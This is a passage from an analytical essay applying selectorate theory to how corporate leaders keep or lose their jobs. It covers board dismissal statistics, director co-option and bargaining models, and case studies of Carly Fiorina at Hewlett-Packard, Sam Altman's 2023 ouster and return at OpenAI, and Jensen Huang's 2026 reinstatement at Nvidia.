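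Hindsight is a bigger problem than these errors. Someone applying the theory at the end of 2004 would have concluded that recent changes had made Fiorina safer, because nearly half of the post-merger board had come from Compaq, directors' pay had doubled, and Compaq's shareholders had enlarged the selectorate. Yet she lost her job within weeks. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith concede that the pay rise may have been a coincidence, but if she had survived, it would have been easy to cite the pay rise as the reason.

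Other writers put more weight on Fiorina's results and style. Fortune's *Why Carly's Big Bet Is Failing* (2005) judged the merger a failure. *The Big Lie* (Bianco, 2010) describes a board that fired her amid accusations of imperiousness. Fiorina (2007) argues in her memoir that the company was about to recover. Counting the coalition is useful on any of these accounts, because directors who had simply lost confidence in her would still have needed six votes on a board of 11. But the count alone doesn't explain why they voted as they did.

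### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Outright dismissals like Fiorina's are rare. The finance professor Lucian Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that boards fire about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives in an average year. Lyman covers a broader set of North American companies from the mid-1990s to 2019 and puts the figure at 3%, peaking at about 4% early in a chief executive's tenure.

Both figures probably leave out some dismissals that companies presented as resignations. Jenter and Lewellen find that supposedly voluntary departures rise from 6.8% a year among the best-performing 5% of companies to 13.7% among the worst 5%. Their broader measure, which counts every departure caused by poor performance, is between 4.4% and 6.4% of chief executives a year.

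The makeup of the board seems to affect whether a chief executive leaves after poor results. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) review the evidence in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, including Weisbach's 1988 study. He found that chief executive turnover depended more on performance when outside directors dominated the board, and did not depend on it when the company's own managers did. This fits selectorate theory well, because managers' careers are tied to the chief executive's and they have the most to lose from a change. Another possible explanation is that managers act on inside information that share prices don't yet reflect, although Hermalin and Weisbach find this less convincing.

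Rare dismissals could also mean that most chief executives are good at their jobs. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tested this with a model in which boards gradually learn how able a chief executive is. The model matches the real dismissal rate only if boards act as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of that sum to entrenchment, meaning personal costs to directors that shareholders don't bear. Removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%, other things being equal.

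Directors' fees could explain a figure as large as $200 million because each director bears only a small part of the loss. Someone who owns 0.01% of the company loses $20,000 when its value falls by $200 million. A director could rationally accept that loss to keep a seat that pays $200,000 a year, or to avoid firing a friend. Taylor's estimate is therefore compatible with the selectorate model, though it can't show whether directors are protecting their fees, their friendships or their reputations for having chosen well. Taylor also notes that shareholders may accept some entrenchment in advance because it helps attract talented people.

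Boards don't judge performance very precisely. Lyman estimates that about 40% of the initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality remains after 15 years. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards were significantly more likely to fire a chief executive after the whole industry had done badly. Economists would expect boards to ignore such shocks, since the chief executive doesn't cause them. The technology industry slumped severely during Fiorina's tenure, so part of her trouble may have been bad luck. The slump also makes the book's comparison of Hewlett-Packard's shares with the Dow Jones index a little unfair to her, because the index covers many industries.

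This finding also fits poorly with the simple selectorate model. In the worked example, a recession did not make the leader less safe, but in practice more chief executives lose their jobs after a bad year for their whole industry.

### Board independence as the result of a bargain

In the selectorate model, chief executives fill their coalitions with the people they like best. Hermalin and Weisbach had already offered a less cynical explanation of friendly boards in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, the chief executive and the existing directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who fills vacancies. The chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming more able than any likely successor.

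The company's early results give the board its first evidence of the chief executive's ability. The two sides then bargain over pay and the board's independence. A chief executive who has done very well is hard to replace and can insist on friendlier directors, while poor results have the opposite effect. Later, the board decides whether investigating the chief executive more closely is worth the effort, and it may dismiss the chief executive because of what it finds. A more independent board is more inclined to investigate.

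In this account, a friendly board is therefore partly a reward for the chief executive's success, and directors may be right to grant it, whereas in selectorate theory it is a way for the chief executive to survive failure. Both theories predict that long-serving chief executives will have friendly boards, so finding that pattern at a company doesn't favor either one.

*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) tested the bargaining account on US companies from 1918 to 2011, using about 87,000 yearly observations. Board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives, then declines each year they stay in the job. The decline is steeper after good results and weaker when an activist investor has targeted the company. Bargaining would produce both patterns. Selectorate theory doesn't obviously predict the steeper decline after good results, since leaders need loyal directors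 most urgently when they are in trouble.

But another of their results supports a more cynical view. Graham and colleagues studied chief executives who died or left because of serious illness, since boards don't choose when that happens. Share returns over the surrounding days were about 3 percentage points higher when the chief executive was powerful than when they were less powerful. If powerful chief executives owed their position to rare ability, their companies' shares should have done worse than the others. Investors apparently thought that some of them had stayed too long. Perhaps chief executives win friendly boards through success and then use them to keep their jobs when the success ends.

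In this research, an average of 3.6 directors leave in the year a company changes its chief executive, and a similar number join. Hewlett-Packard's loss of three directors in Fiorina's first year was therefore normal, although leaving the seats empty was less usual. The board changes at the merger are harder to explain as a reward for success, because she replaced nearly half of the board while the share price was far below its level when she took over. That is closer to what selectorate theory would predict. However, the new directors came as part of the deal, so Compaq's bargaining power may have mattered more than hers.

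### Common errors in the count

The simplest mistake is to count every shareholder. Nearly every Hewlett-Packard shareholder had a vote on the merger but no chance of changing the result alone. eWeek's *Hewlett, HP Street Fight Spills into Court* reported a preliminary margin of 45 million shares out of more than 1.64 billion. A holder on the winning side would have needed more than 45 million shares to reverse that result by abstaining, or more than 22.5 million by switching sides.

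The difference mattered in court, because Hewlett claimed that the company had improperly pressured Deutsche Bank into voting for the merger. eWeek put the bank's votes at 17 million, while CRN reported 17 million to 24 million. Disqualifying even 24 million votes would not have changed the outcome, but switching that many to the other side would have defeated the merger by about 3 million. A list of influential shareholders should therefore be drawn up for a particular vote and its likely margin.

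A more serious error is to assume that directors are independent because the company classifies them that way. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, count a director as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably had some say in choosing them. In their sample of US companies from 1996 to 2010, 47% of the directors on the average board were co-opted, and only 35% were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office.

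Coles and colleagues estimate that when co-option rises by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), the link between poor performance and dismissal weakens by about two-thirds, and pay rises. The official proportion of independent directors explained very little, and independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted ones. This probably explains why Lyman, who used the official classification, found that independence made little difference. Coles and colleagues treat every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which is a rough guide at best.

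They also tested their results using a 2002 rule change, when US stock exchanges began to require that most directors be independent. Companies that fell short had to appoint new independent directors. Because these directors joined under a sitting chief executive, a reform meant to strengthen boards also made them more co-opted. The results held up, which makes it less likely that some hidden difference between companies explains them.

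Co-opted directors may still vote against the chief executive, though. By 2002, at least five of Hewlett-Packard's 11 directors (45%) had joined after Fiorina, which is close to the average, but the board dismissed her three years later. The measure is also uninformative for founders who have always run their companies, because every other director counts as co-opted. In those cases the analyst has to look at who nominated each director and what the director would lose by leaving.

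Lists of directors also go out of date quickly. In the week before Fiorina lost her job, Perkins joined Hewlett-Packard's board and Sanford Litvack left it, on 2 February 2005. An analyst relying on the previous year's proxy statement would have had the wrong list. The committee that chooses candidates deserves the same attention, since it influences who will have a vote next year. The company put Perkins on its nominating committee on 28 February, three weeks after he joined the board (Hewlett-Packard, 2005).

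## Deciding which people without a vote belong in the coalition

A complete list of the people with a vote can still leave out members of the coalition. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after hundreds of employees without a vote threatened to leave. An analyst therefore also needs to list the essential non-voters. It is easy to include too many, because a company depends on far more people than its leader needs to stay in power.

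### People the company needs and people the leader needs

A company can depend on people who have little influence over who runs it. If a power supplier cuts off a data centre, the work there stops, but a new chief executive wouldn't bring the electricity back, so the directors have no reason to appoint one. Engineers who strike over pay can also do a lot of damage, but the board will most likely end the strike by paying them more.

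A person or group without a vote belongs in the coalition only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Could they refuse together? A ministry or a sole supplier can decide alone. A large workforce needs some way to agree, and each member needs a reason to believe that the others will go through with it.
2. Would their refusal hurt before the company could replace them? If the damage takes two years to appear and hiring takes six months, the board can wait.
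3. Would the harm fall on the leader's tenure? Somebody with a vote has to care about the harm, and changing the leader has to be a way of stopping it.

The question about tenure rules out the most people. People without a vote usually can't dismiss anyone themselves, so the analyst should name the directors or shareholders whose minds they would change. Governments are a partial exception, since a court can imprison a chief executive or bar them from office.

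Employees are essential to the present leader if they could drive the leader out by refusing to work for that person. If they would refuse to work for any replacement, they protect the leader from dismissal and are essential to whoever comes next. An analyst shouldn't infer one power from the other, because staff who would leave with a popular founder would not necessarily quit to force the founder out.

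### Measuring how replaceable someone is

Economists have made replaceability precise. *Intra-Firm Bargaining under Non-Binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) models a company whose employees can quit or renegotiate their pay at any time and cannot quickly be replaced from outside. The company bargains with each employee separately, and the two sides split equally whatever they gain from continuing to work together. If someone leaves, the company has to bargain again with everyone who remains.

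Suppose a project earns $12 million and needs one engineer, who has no other job offers. Without her the company earns nothing, so they split the money equally and get $6 million each. Now suppose the company also employs a second engineer who could do the whole job equally well. If either engineer left, the company would bargain with the other and keep $6 million, so it gains from keeping both only if it earns more than that. An equal split makes the company's gain match each engineer's pay, w (in millions), so 12 − 2w − 6 = w and each engineer gets $2 million.

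The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table, which are illustrations and do not come from Stole and Zwiebel's paper.

| Situation | Each engineer gets | The company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, no substitute | $6m | $6m |
| Two engineers, either of whom can do the whole job | $2m | $8m |
| Two engineers, one of whom would earn the company only $9m alone | $3m and $1.5m | $7.5m |
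| Two interchangeable engineers who bargain as one | $3m | $6m |
| The same pair, each with an offer of $4m elsewhere | $5m | $2m |
| Two engineers, both of whom the project needs | $4m | $4m |

The second interchangeable engineer adds nothing to output, but employing her cuts the total wage bill from $6 million to $4 million. Stole and Zwiebel find that companies in this position therefore hire more people than they otherwise would. A large selectorate helps a leader in a similar way, by providing people who could replace current supporters.

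Interchangeable engineers gain by bargaining together. If two engineers are both necessary, bargaining as a bloc would reduce their combined pay from $8 million to $6 million. So a mass threat to resign is mainly useful to people the company could replace one at a time.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that power comes not only from owning a critical resource but also from having access to one, meaning the ability to use it or work with it. The resource could be a machine, an idea or a person. Employees with access can become hard to replace by building skills around the resource that nobody outside has, and can then threaten to withdraw those skills. A leader who controls access therefore has some control over who becomes irreplaceable. At an AI company, the analyst would ask who works with the newest models and the largest clusters of chips, and how many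 colleagues could take over from them.

Neither model is about who runs the company. An engineer with a lot of bargaining power may use it only to get higher pay, so the analyst needs separate evidence that the engineer's refusal to cooperate would threaten the leader.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Dismissing Altman as chief executive took four votes, so he needed two allies to block it and had only Brockman.

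The board had started the year with nine members. Sutskever has testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. As at Hewlett-Packard, which directors had left mattered more than how many seats remained.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. In the memo he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the board relied on it in part when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman on 17 November, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Murati, who became interim chief executive,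 testified at the trial that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, The Standard reported. Altman testified that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors had barely explained it (Quartz, 2026).

The directors seem to have given little thought to people without a vote. Sutskever said he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he says a director should have contacted him first.

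Brockman resigned, and OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive unless Altman returned. The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival whose leaders would have taken charge, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Microsoft said it would employ all of them.

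Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar's account of Nadella's testimony. Nadella put the cost of matching their pay and equity at nearly $25 billion. That is about $32 million each if spread evenly over 770 people, and almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

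The employees also had money at stake in OpenAI itself. They held units that entitled them to a share of its profits, and the company was about to let them sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, wrote during the crisis that key employees' units would have been worth $10 million or more. It also wrote that the board had destroyed the sale and that Microsoft would probably compensate them with its own shares. But the sale went ahead in early 2024, under Altman.

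Late on 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, though at first without a board seat. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

### Three explanations of Altman's return

One explanation is that the staff already belonged to the coalition. More than 90% of them signed, so they could clearly act together. They would also have been hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, although the number has since grown. Sutskever's change of mind shows that the threat affected someone with a vote.

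The staff's threat to leave did not affect every director in the same way. By Sutskever's account, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. If every director had held that view, the board might have let the staff leave. Employees' influence therefore depends partly on what the directors value, which is harder to find out than the number of signatures.

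Also, the letter shows only that the staff were essential to Altman's successors. Murati and Shear each held the job for a few days and could not keep it without the staff's support. Nobody knows whether the staff could have removed Altman if they had turned against him.

Another explanation gives more weight to Microsoft's offer. Someone who resigns alone risks losing both colleagues and equity. Microsoft offered everyone a job in the same place, under the same boss, probably with similar pay. In the bargaining example, outside offers of this kind cut the company's share from $6 million to $2 million even when the engineers were already united.

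However, talks about Altman's return had started over the weekend, before Microsoft announced its offer, and skilled AI researchers could work elsewhere. Nadella testified that he was trying to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting their own company. The cost also gave Microsoft a good reason to prefer that OpenAI survive. Because the board gave in, the employees never had to show how many would leave.

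A third possibility is that the staff were protecting their money. This would explain why so many signed, including some who presumably had little personal attachment to Altman. Sutskever is a partial counterexample, because he voted for a dismissal that put his equity at risk and denied being worried about it at the time. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The board could have tested this explanation by promising to complete the share sale under a new chief executive. Employees who mainly wanted the money would then have had less reason to insist on Altman.

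These explanations are compatible. In selectorate theory, supporters are loyal because the leader rewards them, so a financial motive is no reason to exclude the staff from the coalition. Their leverage came from their scarce skills, which made the threat serious, and Microsoft's offer probably explains why so many could make it within three days. The result may not apply to OpenAI today, because employees who have already sold shares have less to lose from a change of leader.

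### When staff protests change policy

Employees can change what a company does without influencing who leads it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, though Sundar Pichai's job as chief executive was never in serious doubt. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, so giving it up did Google much less harm than a long dispute with engineers would have.

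Google was less willing to give in to employees when more money was involved. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. After the Maven protests, Google had pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 for protesting against its work for the Israeli military. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. The protests may have helped, although the newspaper's findings could have been enough on their own.

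Former employees have even less leverage, because they have no work to withhold. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case against the company in April 2025, when it planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI announced the next month that the nonprofit would stay in charge. However, it had also been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal powers over the change. Their influence is a more likely explanation for the decision than the brief.

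A single resignation, unlike a collective refusal, can attract attention without putting much pressure on the company. For example, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner publicly left Google DeepMind in July 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local.

Some OpenAI employees have openly opposed the company's president, Greg Brockman, with political donations. Mission Local found that Brockman and his wife had given $50 million to two political networks, one of which spent $6 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supports AI safety regulation. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000, and three larger donors gave $405,000 to groups that supported him, which together came to about 1% of what the Brockmans gave. But nobody stopped work or refused to cooperate unless Brockman left.

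The Brookings essay acknowledges that AI researchers' power has limits. Leaders control the budgets for training models, and others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. The few well-known protests suggest that employees do best when the company loses little by giving them what they want, or when a large share of them could leave at once. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since companies may abandon unpopular plans before anyone protests publicly.

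### Suppliers and lenders

Microsoft could have qualified as an essential non-voter even without OpenAI's staff. It had no board seat, but it supplied custom-built supercomputers and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft also had a contractual right to take part in major decisions affecting how OpenAI commercialized that technology. Microsoft could act alone, and OpenAI could hardly have replaced so much computing capacity in a week.

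Microsoft could also risk a confrontation. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft's position in AI would not disappear if OpenAI collapsed, saying "We have agency." But the testimony is about Microsoft offering people jobs, not threatening to cut off OpenAI's computers. Microsoft's power as a supplier may have influenced the directors without anyone mentioning it, which makes that influence difficult to prove.

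The evidence of Microsoft's influence over the new board is stronger. WIRED reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. In messages that GeekWire describes, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Altman was part of the conversation. Nadella calls Microsoft's comments suggestions, and Microsoft, which had no vote, could not formally veto anyone. Still, a supplier that helps decide who gets a vote has more influence than most small shareholders.

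An ordinary supplier, such as a chipmaker that sells to an AI company on normal terms, fails the test because it has little reason to care who signs the order. The chipmaker might belong in the coalition if it had extended the company a lot of credit or had agreed to a deal because it trusted one executive.

A bank has little power over a company's management while the company meets the terms of its loans, but if the company breaks one, the bank can often demand early repayment or set conditions for not doing so. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied US non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. In any year, 10% to 20% reported breaking a financial condition of a loan, and more chief executives left afterwards. Poor results could cause both the breach and the departure, so the pattern doesn't prove that lenders demanded a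 new leader. But when a company is close to breaking its loan terms, its lender may belong in the coalition despite having no seat on the board.

### Nvidia in November 2026

Suppose a company's chief executive resigns and also leaves the board, losing his vote. If ten directors remain and all of them vote, he needs six votes to return, because a tie would keep him out.

Investors started campaigning for Jensen Huang before he resigned, according to *Nvidia investors rush to keep Jensen despite private disappointment* (Mills, 2026). Within days, the fund managers Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker wrote to the board asking for a slow and deliberate decision about the company's leadership, as *Investors urge board to consider return of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. Musk also warned that Nvidia would lose important deals without Huang. These investors had votes, but their letter could influence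 the directors much sooner than an annual meeting could.

Employees also reacted quickly. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) describes the response on an internal suggestion page one day after the resignation. Nader Khalil, a manager, then wrote to the ten directors and about 60 executives who had reported to Huang, warning that "irreplaceable" people were thinking of leaving. By 20 November, the Hindustan Times headline *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 'employees' seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave a much larger number, with quotation marks around "employees". Nvidia had about 36,000 staff in early 2025, so even if all 10,000 were genuine, they were at most 28% of the workforce.

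Support on this scale was a weaker threat than the one OpenAI faced. *英伟达技术总监致信董事会*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports no sign of mass departures, and interim chief executive Colette Kress said chips planned for 2027 and 2028 were on schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit* reports one resignation. Losing senior engineers could eventually have done serious harm, but a board could expect to have months to replace them or persuade them to stay. No other company had publicly offered to hire everyone. The contrast gives some support to the view that Microsoft's offer made a difference at OpenAI, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

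The employees did not persuade the board at first. On 17 November, after Khalil's letter had become public, chairman Harvey Jones told investors that Nvidia did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. President Trump had said the day before that he "would not mind" Huang's return, so his mild public support wasn't enough either.

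Trump's administration became more closely involved over the following weekend. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes reporting by the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* that Vice President JD Vance spoke to Huang and worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not consider him a security threat and a statement that he faced no criminal charges. Trump said he first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief, because he couldn't recommend Huang and then see somebody indicted.

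On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly urged the board to take Huang back. The board met that night, and the next morning Nvidia announced a unanimous vote to reinstate him. Its shares rose more than 30% that day. Nvidia wrote in the announcement that the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was therefore confident that his return posed no national security risk.

The administration passes the test more easily than the staff do. It could decide alone, and the directors could not get an official view of the security risk from anyone else. The problem also concerned Huang personally. An official warning that a particular chief executive is a security risk can make it impossible for the board to keep them. Issuing export rules does not make a government part of the leader's coalition, because such rules would restrict Nvidia under any chief executive.

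In *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), the law professor Ann Lipton says Huang's return became inevitable once the directors were no longer legally vulnerable. She thinks they could have been personally liable for poor oversight if they hadn't pushed him to resign. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because a president's assurance does not bind a court or stop shareholders from suing, and investigations into smuggled chips and Nvidia's disclosures were still open. But the directors could now cite official advice if anyone challenged their decision, which they could not do on 12 November.

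Different parts of the US government should also be counted as separate coalition members. Members of Congress from both parties were investigating Nvidia while the White House was helping Huang. His position depended on the administration's support, and support from a congressional committee would not have replaced it.

### Separating a government's influence from the credit it claims

Politicians have good reasons to exaggerate their part in a popular decision. A White House spokesman said that Trump was "totally involved", and The News International's *JD Vance played key role in Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's reinstatement* (2026) repeats White House allies' claim that Vance was central. The share price was up by nearly a third, which gave the White House a reason to claim credit. Opponents may exaggerate too, because a larger White House role makes a bigger scandal.

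The accounts differ on who spoke to the directors. *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he was "represented at the board". Mollman cites a report by the news site Semafor that Trump himself joined the meeting by telephone. Lotz also reports Democratic congressman Ro Khanna's claim that Huang told lawmakers Vance called the board. All three could be true if there were several conversations, but Khanna was relaying Huang's account of a call between other people.

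The directors needed an official answer about the security risk, and only the government could give one. For a coalition count, this matters more than who made the call. Nvidia's own acknowledgement is better evidence of that need than anything from the White House, because directors usually want to appear independent. But the acknowledgement also partly serves their interests, because they can blame the officials who advised them if Huang turns out to be a risk.

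The assurances may not have been the only reason the board changed its mind. It did so within a week of ruling out Huang's return, and immediately after receiving the assurances, but by then the directors had also faced more than a week of pressure from investors and staff while the shares were falling. Trump himself said that the lower share price had made the board "a lot easier to convince". If so, shareholders' losses contributed to a reversal for which his administration took credit.

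The evidence is therefore strong that the administration could have blocked Huang's return by refusing to reassure the board. The evidence that it forced him on reluctant directors is weaker, since they may have wanted him back all along but feared the legal consequences. Either way, the administration belongs on the list of essential non-voters, because Huang could not easily have returned without its cooperation.

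Selectorate theory also predicts that Huang will have to keep rewarding a supporter this important, and some possible rewards are already under discussion. Gooding reports in *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales* that Vance said he expected Nvidia to be "a partner" in keeping advanced chips away from the wrong people. Khanna says Huang told lawmakers that someone from the White House had asked him to contribute to the president's ballroom project, and that he did so while the administration was reviewing its policy on chip exports. Huang said the contribution and the review were unconnected.

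If Nvidia made a concession that was against its interests, that it had previously resisted and that the law did not require, this would be better evidence than cooperation alone that Huang was giving something up in exchange for support. Cooperation would not confirm the prediction by itself, because Nvidia and Trump already agree on some things, including more access to the Chinese market for American technology companies.

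## Measuring coalition size from company filings and testing the predictions

Counting a coalition by hand, as with Hewlett-Packard, OpenAI and Nvidia, takes a lot of work for each company and leaves room for hindsight bias. A statistical test needs W and S for hundreds of companies, and companies don't report either number. In their 2004 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated both from annual reports and proxy statements. They checked whether the estimates predicted how companies reward insiders, how fast they grow and whether they commit accounting fraud.

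### The sample and the stand-ins for W and S

The sample combines 372 randomly chosen US listed companies with 91 that faced allegations of accounting fraud, and covers 1989 to 2001. Each observation is one company in one year. Complete data exist for 1,395 of these company-years, and 141 of them fall one or two years before an alleged fraud. The list of frauds up to 1999 came from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

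The table shows the main stand-ins for W and S. Averages are for the 1,395 company-years.

| Measure | Stands for | Average | What it captures badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and directors | W | 12.5 | Includes officers who have no influence over who leads the company |
| Officers receiving stock options | W | 2.6 | Leaves out outside directors and depends on the company's pay policy |
| External directors | A smaller W, for a given number of officers and directors | 5.9 | Plays down people who can vote to dismiss the chief executive |
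| Shares outstanding (logarithm) | S | 16.3, or about 11.5 million shares | Counts shares, not owners, so a stock split raises it without adding anyone |
| Ownership concentration | A smaller S | 0.15 | Barely distinguishes one large institution from many small ones |

The first two measures correlate at only 0.37, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of W. The third is the hardest to defend. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that outside directors are less likely than officers to be important insiders, but outside directors are more likely to belong to the formal coalition, because only directors vote on dismissal.

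They try to correct for this with outside directors' pay. A director who gets a nominal fee is probably not in the coalition, and a better-paid one probably is, but very high pay suggests a small coalition rewarded with private goods. Coalition size (W) should therefore rise and then fall as directors' pay increases. The risk of fraud should follow the same pattern, because in this theory it grows with W. The estimated risk instead falls and then rises.

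The measures of S also have some odd features. The formula for concentration adds all the institutions' holdings together, so a company where one fund owns 40% gets almost the same score as a company where 40 funds own 1% each. It also ignores the insiders' stake if no officer received options that year. The measure for the largest owner is described as that owner's stake divided by all the stock that small investors don't hold, but the formula in the appendix divides by the stock they do hold. If the largest owner has 20% and small investors have 40%, the description gives a third and the formula, before rescaling, gives a half.

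### Private rewards and growth

In this test, private goods are the salaries, fees and other payments to directors and senior managers. Public goods are dividends plus the company's entire market value. On average, private goods made up about 4% of the two combined. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that having three more coalition members is associated with a fall in this share to about 3%.

This is close to what the worked example in the model section predicts. With p at 0.5, the value that reproduced the 4% average, raising W from 12 to 15 lowers the private share from 4.0% to 3.2%.

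However, the estimate assumes that the three new members count towards both of the first two measures. Each additional officer or director is associated with a fall in the private share of only 0.06 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and each additional officer receiving options with a fall of 0.22 points. Three new outside directors without options would therefore lower the private share by about 0.2 points rather than a whole point.

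Company size could also explain the pattern. Executive pay tends to rise more slowly than market value, so large companies should have a lower private share whatever their W. *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance* (Wintoki, Linck and Netter, 2012), a study of 6,000 companies, found that large companies also tend to have different boards from small ones. The 2004 test controls for the number of shares, but that is only a rough measure of size.

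The 4% figure depends on comparing one year's pay with the whole value of the company. With the sample's average ratios, a company worth $100 million would pay its insiders about $3.8 million a year and its shareholders about $120,000 in dividends. If the calculation covered only what the company paid out that year, private goods would be about 97% of the total. Neither figure is quite right. Shareholders also gain when the share price rises, so the year's change in market value would be a fairer comparison. The choice matters a great deal because the chief executive's discretion in the model depends on the proportion of private goods.

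In the other main result, three more coalition members go with about 10% more growth in market value over a year. Dividends hardly change. The direction fits the theory, but the size is hard to believe. In the worked example with p at 0.5, the same increase in W raises spending on public goods by only about 2%, although fuller versions of the theory also predict that larger coalitions generate more resources. If the estimate were causal and lasted, adding three insiders would more than double a company's value within ten years, and shareholders would presumably have noticed such a large gain.

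Much of the causation seems more likely to run from growth to W. A fast-growing company hires more senior managers and often pays them in options, which raises both measures of W.

Firm fixed effects reduce such problems by comparing each company only with itself in other years, which removes any lasting differences between companies. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used them, the effects of governance became weaker. They consider this unsurprising, because they had only 3.2 years of data for the average company and W seldom changed in that time. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the results come mostly from comparing different companies, which differ in many ways besides W.

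The small range of W causes trouble more generally. Coalitions in countries can range from a handful of generals to millions of voters, while the number of officers and directors in this sample runs from 2 to 31. The largest business coalitions are probably in partnerships, where thousands of partners may have a say, but these don't file the necessary reports. The paper argues that finding any effect over such a narrow range is impressive. The narrow range also makes the results more vulnerable to errors in measuring W, since a mistake of three people is nearly as large as a typical difference between companies.

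### Why a larger coalition could mean more fraud

The theory also predicts that companies with larger coalitions are more likely to commit accounting fraud, even though large coalitions are supposed to make leaders perform better. A chief executive who depends on many people has less in reserve for a bad year and is more likely to be dismissed over poor results. This gives the executive more reason to hide poor results by overstating profits.

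A company can overstate its profits for some time, but it can't pay salaries or dividends without the cash. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expected companies heading for fraud to pay insiders and shareholders less than usual while reporting normal or better growth. They estimated what each company would normally pay, given its W and S, using only companies with no fraud accusation around that time. Companies accused of fraud in the same year or the next two had a private share about 0.8 percentage points below the expected level. Their dividends were also lower than expected, and their growth in market value was not statistically different from other companies'.

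They see this as evidence that fear of dismissal is the usual motive. Underpaid executives are hard to explain by greed alone, but the measure of pay has two problems.

The private share falls whenever market value rises, including when fraud causes the rise. If false accounts inflated a company's market value by 25%, a private share of 4% would drop to 3.2% even if executives received the same amount. That drop is as large as the gap in the data. The comparison includes years when the alleged fraud was already under way, so fraud may explain some of the apparent underpayment.

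The measure also leaves out stock options, which gain value when the share price rises, so an executive with a modest salary and many options has a financial reason to inflate the price. In the main fraud estimates, options for top executives are associated with a higher risk of fraud, although the estimate is imprecise. Perks are also associated with a higher risk when the overall private share is held constant. Greed therefore remains a plausible motive for many of these frauds.

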